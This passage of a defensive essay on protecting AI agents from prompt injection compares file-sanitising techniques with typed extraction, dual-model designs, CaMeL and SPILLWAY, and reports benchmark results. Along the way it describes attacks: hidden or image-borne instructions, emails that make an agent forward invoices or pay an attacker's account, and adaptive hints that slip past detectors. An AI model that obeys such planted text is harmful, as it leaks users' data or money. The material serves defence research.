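This design can withstand an attacker taking over the transformer, the component most at risk because it parses complicated, hostile files. A compromised transformer can send bad data, but the verifier never has to interpret the original file and accepts only a simple structure that leaves little room for an exploit. Everfox builds its verifier from a configurable chip that runs no software, so it has no software bugs to exploit, although the chip's logic could still contain mistakes.

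The verifier can be simple because the transformer has already done the complicated processing. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus, of the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends choosing a format that is easy to parse and generating the checking code automatically from a machine-readable description of that format. Mistakes in code that handles incoming data have caused serious vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, which let attackers read a server's memory by sending a message that overstated its own length.

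*Smooks DFDL Filter in a Cross Domain Solution*, a 2021 blog post by the developer cjmamo, shows what a verifier might do with a real format. The filter checks files in NITF, a format that national security systems use for images and their metadata, against a formal description of the format. It takes each file apart, reassembles the valid ones and sends them on, and sets the invalid ones aside for a person to investigate.

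A data diode is hardware that transfers data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) reports that some commercial data diodes cost more than $100,000, but that engineers can build one from ordinary fibre-optic network equipment. Lost data is a problem because the receiver can't signal the sender to resend it. The researchers transferred terabytes through their own data diode to study these losses, and found that sending data more slowly sometimes made the transfer less reliable.

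A one-way path prevents malware on the trusted side from sending secrets back along the same path. It also gives a compromised transformer no feedback about what happened to its output. But many services need replies, and Everfox's product has a second one-way path in the opposite direction for email and web traffic. An attacker may then learn something from the replies.

The NCSC is now replacing this pattern. In May 2026 it published *Cross domain approach and architecture* for organisations that expect targeted attacks through previously unknown vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will gradually replace the original import and export patterns. The new approach covers the whole path data takes through an organisation and doesn't rely on a single appliance at the boundary. It still uses a sequence of steps that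 build confidence in the data as it moves.

There is little published evidence on how often CDR fails. Glasswall, another vendor, quotes a favourable assessment by a US government office, but the quotation includes no figures. The case for CDR therefore rests mostly on its design, and it is fairly strong for malware, because a program hidden in a document can't run if the new file has no place for it.

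### Why ordinary language is harder to disarm

CDR depends on file formats having specifications. The specification of a word-processing format defines where macros go, so a tool can leave them out without analysing what they do. Formats still allow some ambiguity, as shown by polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, but a tool can avoid much of it by writing a new file.

Natural language has no specification that separates instructions from information. "Please send the signed copy to Anna" might be a task for an AI assistant, a request to the person reading the letter, or a quotation from an old email. The right interpretation depends on who wrote the sentence, who is reading it and what the user wants. The firewall sanitiser therefore had to judge which sentences were instructions.

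The dangerous part of a file is also usually easier to do without. Most people can read a letter without its macros. But the reader of an invoice needs the account number, so all three types of CDR would keep it even if it were false.

CDR protects the computer and leaves the reader to decide whether to believe the document. This isn't a fault in CDR, but an AI model is both the reader and the software that needs protection, so the decision is left to the component under attack.

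For the same reason, a format's safety depends on what the recipient does with it, and a format that is simple for ordinary software can be dangerous for a language model. Plain text is one of the safest formats to open in a text editor, because the editor only displays it, but a language model can act on any sentence in it. Any grid of pixels is harmless to a well-made image viewer, but the pixels can show an instruction, such as one to forward last month's invoices, and a model that can read images might obey it.

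Databases had a similar problem. If a website inserts a customer's name into a database command, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" could make the database treat the rest of the name as part of the command, and an attacker could enter a "name" that contains a harmful command. Deleting apostrophes would damage real names. Engineers found a better solution, which is to send the command and the name separately so that the database never treats the name as a command. Poll (2024) warns more generally in *Secure Input Handling* that validating or cleaning inputs can be entirely the wrong remedy, and that some input problems are really output problems.

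A database can strictly separate instructions from data, which is a better defence than translating its inputs. Language models receive both through the same channel and have no equally reliable way to keep them apart, so defenders translate the inputs instead.

### Hidden and visible text

Flattening a document into a picture helps with instructions that the user can't see. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, lists several places where attackers can hide text in a document, including metadata, images, and white text on a white background. The picture doesn't carry over the file's metadata, and pure white text on a white background is indistinguishable from the background in the pixels. The user and the model then see the same page, unless the system shrinks the picture and different text appears, as in an image-scaling attack. Very pale grey text might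 still be legible to a model but not to a person.

Extracting text can expose a model to hidden instructions instead of removing them. *Countermind* recommends collecting a document's main text, comments, annotations and metadata, and using text recognition on its images. This helps a detector, which should examine every place an attacker could hide an instruction. But a translator that passed all of this text to the target model would deliver instructions the user had never seen.

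Flattening a page into an image leaves any visible instructions in place. But Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that models follow instructions less often in images than in text, so giving a model the flattened page may still be safer than giving it the extracted text.

### What carries over to AI translators

The most useful lesson is to assume that an attacker can take over the translator. An attacker needs a software bug to take over a document converter, but a persuasive sentence may be enough to take over a language model. The translator should therefore have no network access, no tools and no private information beyond what the translation requires. It should start each input with an empty context. If a paraphraser handled 50 emails in one conversation, an instruction in the first could change how it rewrote the other 49.

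Even when isolated, a compromised translator can produce a false but valid output. This risk is bigger with an AI translator than with Dangerzone, because a person reads Dangerzone's output and decides what to do, while an AI agent might act on the translator's output immediately, for example by paying an invoice.

One-way transfer is harder to copy in an AI system. A developer can stop the target model from sending anything back to the translator, but an outside attacker may still learn whether an attack worked from the agent's reply to an email or a change to a shared document. The attacker could then use that feedback to improve the attack. Limiting visible responses and repeated attempts would slow this process.

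The NCSC's principles, as Everfox lists them, also include telling users when a transformation has affected the content. This would help with AI translators because users can't tell from a fluent paraphrase that an amount or a warning is missing. Ordinary software could detect some losses, such as omitted images or numbers that appear only in the original. It should report them to the user and not to the target model, because a report that quoted the missing text could pass the attack on to the model.

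A simpler output and an independent check work best together. A free-text paraphrase is a poor output by this standard, because it can express almost anything the original could. Another language model could check it, but that model would have to read text the attacker had influenced, so the same attack might work on it. If the output is a date or one of five options, a few lines of ordinary code can check it without reading the original.

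Such a check can confirm that a value has the right form, but not that it is true. A false account number with the right number of digits would pass.

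## Restricting the translator's output to fixed fields

Typed extraction turns an input into fixed fields with restricted values, such as a date, a number or one of five options. A language model reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields. Ordinary code then rejects any output that doesn't match a schema, which lists the fields and their allowed values. The model has no tools, so it can't act on what it reads.

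Typed extraction is designed on the assumption that an attacker may take over the translator, whereas a free-text sanitiser has to resist the attacker's instructions. In *SPA* (2026), a recent example, the model that handles untrusted data has no tools and no memory of the agent's plan, and must reply with a single object that matches a schema.

Suppose an assistant sorts a company's mail, and the extractor gives each message one of five labels: invoice, reminder, receipt, advert or other. An attacker who takes over the extractor can make it choose the wrong label, but none of the labels can carry an instruction such as "forward last month's invoices to this address".

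### How much a field can carry

A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, whatever the attacker writes. For free text, the limit is the number of tokens multiplied by log₂ of the vocabulary size.

| Output | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of five options | 2.3 bits |
| A date in a given year | 8.5 bits |
| An eight-digit account number | 26.6 bits |
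| 100 free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | About 1,560 bits |

A long list of numbers could encode a sentence if each number stood for a letter, and so could a single number with hundreds of digits. A schema therefore needs to limit the length of lists and the range of numbers.

Limiting the number of bits restricts what an attacker can express, but not the harm a wrong value can do. An account number is too short to hold an instruction, but a false one can divert a £2,400 payment. Even a yes-or-no field is dangerous if "yes" triggers the payment. A developer should consider what the worst permitted value would do. For example, the extractor could choose from a list of known suppliers, and ordinary code could take the account number from the company's records. An attacker could still get the wrong supplier paid, but could not redirect the money to their own account.

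### Agents that see only numbers and options

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents that receive only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists. They enforced the schema with structured outputs, a feature of commercial models, and limited the length of lists.

A separate model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The shopping agent receives the median scores and doesn't read the reviews. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. The bug-fixing agent receives the bug type and the files and line numbers that might be responsible, instead of the bug report.

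| Agent | Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, typed fields | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Each agent faced only one fixed attack, but the argument for security rests on the design of the fields, which have no room for an instruction. An attacker can still supply misleading values, such as a top score for a bad product, but Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection. Using the median score limits the effect of any one review.

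The first two agents lost no utility because a few numbers or time slots contain all the information they need. Bug reports often explain in words what a program should do, and the bug-fixing agent lost a third of its utility without that explanation. Its schema also took considerable testing to design.

Some of the same researchers later let a little free text through. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gave the bug report to one agent and let another change the code. The first agent follows the second one's progress and can send it short hints, which a detector checks for injections. With hints of up to 100 characters, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of bugs, compared with 61.2% with no defence and none when the agents couldn't communicate. Static attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time without the defence and never with it.

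Hu and colleagues then adapted the attack by optimising malicious hints and planting an instruction in the bug report that made the first agent copy them. A malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the second agent followed it in 11 of those, a 4.7% success rate overall. None of the 11 attacks worked again in five reruns, so success seems to depend on chance, but an attacker can file many bug reports. When the researchers raised the limit on hints from 50 to 200 characters, both utility and attack success increased. Short hints therefore reduce utility much less than typed fields do on similar tasks, but they don't provide the same guarantee.

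### Tool-result parsing

Developers can't write a schema in advance for every tool and request. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have the agent's model write one for each tool call. Their ParseData module works as follows:

1. The agent decides to call a tool, such as a contact search.
2. The model lists the minimum data it needs from the result, with the format of each item and any limits on its value. An email address has to follow the usual pattern, for example, and an age has to be between 0 and 120.
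3. The tool runs, and the model extracts the listed items from the result, writing "None" for any it can't find. Its prompt tells it to ignore any instructions in the result.
4. The agent receives the extracted values instead of the original result.

A contact search might return an email address, a phone number, a postal address and comments. If the agent needs only the email address, restricting the translator's output to that field should remove any instruction hidden in the comments.

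However, the model applies the formats by following its prompt, and the paper describes no separate code that checks them. An attacker who took over the model could therefore put a sentence in a date field. The model can also request free text as one of its fields.

When the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, extraction may keep the injection along with the rest of the text. A second module, CheckTool, shows the tool result to the model and checks whether it responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent unchanged; otherwise, the system either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call. CheckTool combines a detector with a free-text sanitiser, and has no schema to limit what gets through.

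The table gives results on *AgentDojo* for the strongest of three fixed attacks, which imitates an important message from the user. "Both" means ParseData followed by CheckTool.

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Both | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
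| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Both | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

ParseData alone stopped most attacks. Adding CheckTool stopped nearly all the rest, but the two together reduced Qwen3-32B's benign utility by almost half. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. A simpler defence, which lets the agent use only the tools it selects before starting, left Qwen3-32B with 72.2% benign utility and 7.9% attack success.

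None of the attacks targeted the parser. Yu and colleagues also point out that a false value in the correct format gets through. For example, an attacker could substitute their own email address for that of a doctor the user wants to pay. *AgentDojo* mostly tests whether attackers can trigger unauthorised tool calls, so the results provide little evidence about this risk.

### Using a value without reading it

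An agent can often use a value without reading it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a system with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs commands for the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The next commands are to have the quarantined model summarise VAR1, store the summary as VAR2, and show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the names VAR1 and VAR2, so instructions in the email can't reach it. Willison lets the privileged model receive an output only if the controller can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

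*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern and five related ones. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from predefined actions and never sees their results | Word a request so that the model chooses the wrong action |
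| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Get a wrong value for the attacker's own document |
| Two models | The privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | Change the values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that handles the untrusted values | Change the values |
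| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model wrote from the prompt |

For map-reduce, the paper gives the example of an agent that searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could do the same with a real invoice, and the malicious file can't affect how the system treats the others.

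A fixed plan can still be unsafe. If it allows an agent to search for and move files, an injection could make the agent find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications, because they don't expect general-purpose agents to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

### CaMeL

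*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker without reading any untrusted text.

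The researchers' own system, CaMeL, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Before seeing any untrusted data, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and checks these records against security policies before each tool call. A policy might allow the program to send email only to trusted addresses. An address extracted from an email would count as untrusted unless it was already on the user's list, and the system would ask the user before sending anything to it.

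The program passes the address to the email tool without interpreting it as an instruction, much as a database can receive a customer's name separately from a command. This protects the choice of actions and, if the policies are right, the values used in them.

CaMeL is very secure in tests but completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. When Hu and colleagues ran it on *AgentDojo* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 41.5% to zero, but utility fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. They had cut CaMeL's maximum attempts per task from ten to three, and they give the utility reported in CaMeL's own paper as about 35%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of benign tasks.

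The privileged model has to plan before seeing the data, so it struggles with tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks switched on, because the policies made many of the others impossible. Users also have to write and maintain the policies, and they may start approving everything if they receive too many requests.

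### Checking where an action goes

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) instead lets the agent read free text, but separates cleaning that text from deciding which people, accounts and files the agent may act on.

Many tools already return data in typed fields. An email has a sender field as well as a body, and a bank transaction has a recipient field. SPILLWAY records the addresses, account numbers and other identities in these fields before the tool result becomes text for the model. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code checks its target in roughly this order:

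1. If the user named the target, it passes.
2. If the target came from a typed field and doesn't also appear in free text, it passes.
3. If a fixed rule covers the case, such as an email address from a source the user told the agent to use, it passes.
4. Otherwise, the system refuses the action, although a separate judge model can approve some refused actions if the user's request implies both the target and the content.

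Before the agent reads a tool result, a rule-based sanitiser removes forged chat messages, instructions to the agent, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It records what it removes, and the system never asks the judge about a target in that record. In tests without the sanitiser, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

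This would help with the false account number on the printing firm's invoice, because that number is in free text, whereas the number from the last payment is in a typed field. But a genuine notice that a supplier had changed banks would probably fail the same checks, so the user would have to enter the new number.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on the four parts of *AgentDojo*, using the important-message attack. The table gives averages over the twelve combinations. An attack counts as successful if it sends an action to a target the user never named.

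| Defence | What decides whether an action goes ahead | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | Target checks, with a judge for some refusals | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| MELON | Comparison with a second run without the user's request | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| Progent | Policy written by a model | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
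| DRIFT | Model that compares each action with a plan | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| ROPE | Checks on where values came from, using sources a model selected | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

SPILLWAY stopped all 2,847 attacks and reduced benign utility by less than two percentage points. It added less than one model call per task, compared with 2.2 to 13.6 for MELON, Progent and DRIFT in tests on one of the models. ROPE did better when a stronger model selected the sources, but in a wider comparison it still let through 1.5% of attacks on average, while SPILLWAY let through none.

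Tests of the individual parts on Qwen3-8B show why it helps to separate the two decisions. The target checks stopped every attack without the sanitiser or the judge. Adding the sanitiser raised utility under attack by about 10 percentage points on the Slack and travel tasks, because the agent no longer saw the attacker's instructions and tried to follow them. The sanitiser therefore mainly helped the agent finish its work, and its mistakes mattered less because the target checks still prevented the agent from sending anything to the attacker.

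The evidence that SPILLWAY works against adaptive attackers is weaker. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks from PISmith, a model trained to write injections. The attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time with no defence and 0.6% of the time with SPILLWAY, but PISmith hadn't adapted them to SPILLWAY. An attacker who did adapt might focus on the fixed rules and the judge.

An attacker who sends an email also controls a typed field, because the sender's address is the attacker's own. SPILLWAY blocked all 126 attacks in a test of this case, but an undefended agent obeyed only one of them. SPILLWAY stopped that one because the email's text repeated the address. An instruction to "reply with last month's invoices" wouldn't need to repeat the address, so stopping that attack might depend on the sanitiser. Target checks also can't stop an attacker from putting false information in the agent's answer or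 in a message to a legitimate recipient.

### Tasks that need free text

The main objection to typed extraction is that many tasks need free text. No short list of fields can replace an email that the user wants translated, and an agent installing a program may need to follow the instructions that come with it.

Willison's pattern can handle some of these tasks. A quarantined model can summarise or translate an email, and the controller can show the result to the user without passing it to the privileged model. The text can be any length, because nothing in it can make the agent call a tool.

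A summary can still mislead the user, for example by giving a false account number or persuading them to copy private data into a website. Displaying text can also leak data without the user doing anything, because a program that loads an image from the attacker's website can send private information in the image's address. Willison therefore recommends allowing links and images only from approved sites. The user also has to avoid pasting the text back into the chat, where the privileged model would treat it as trusted.

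Showing text to the user doesn't help when the agent has to act on what the text says. If the user asks it to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, a quarantined model has to read the email and the user's private messages to write the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could make that model hide sensitive data in the reply, even if the privileged model never reads it. The user could check the draft before it goes out, but might not notice data encoded in invisible characters.
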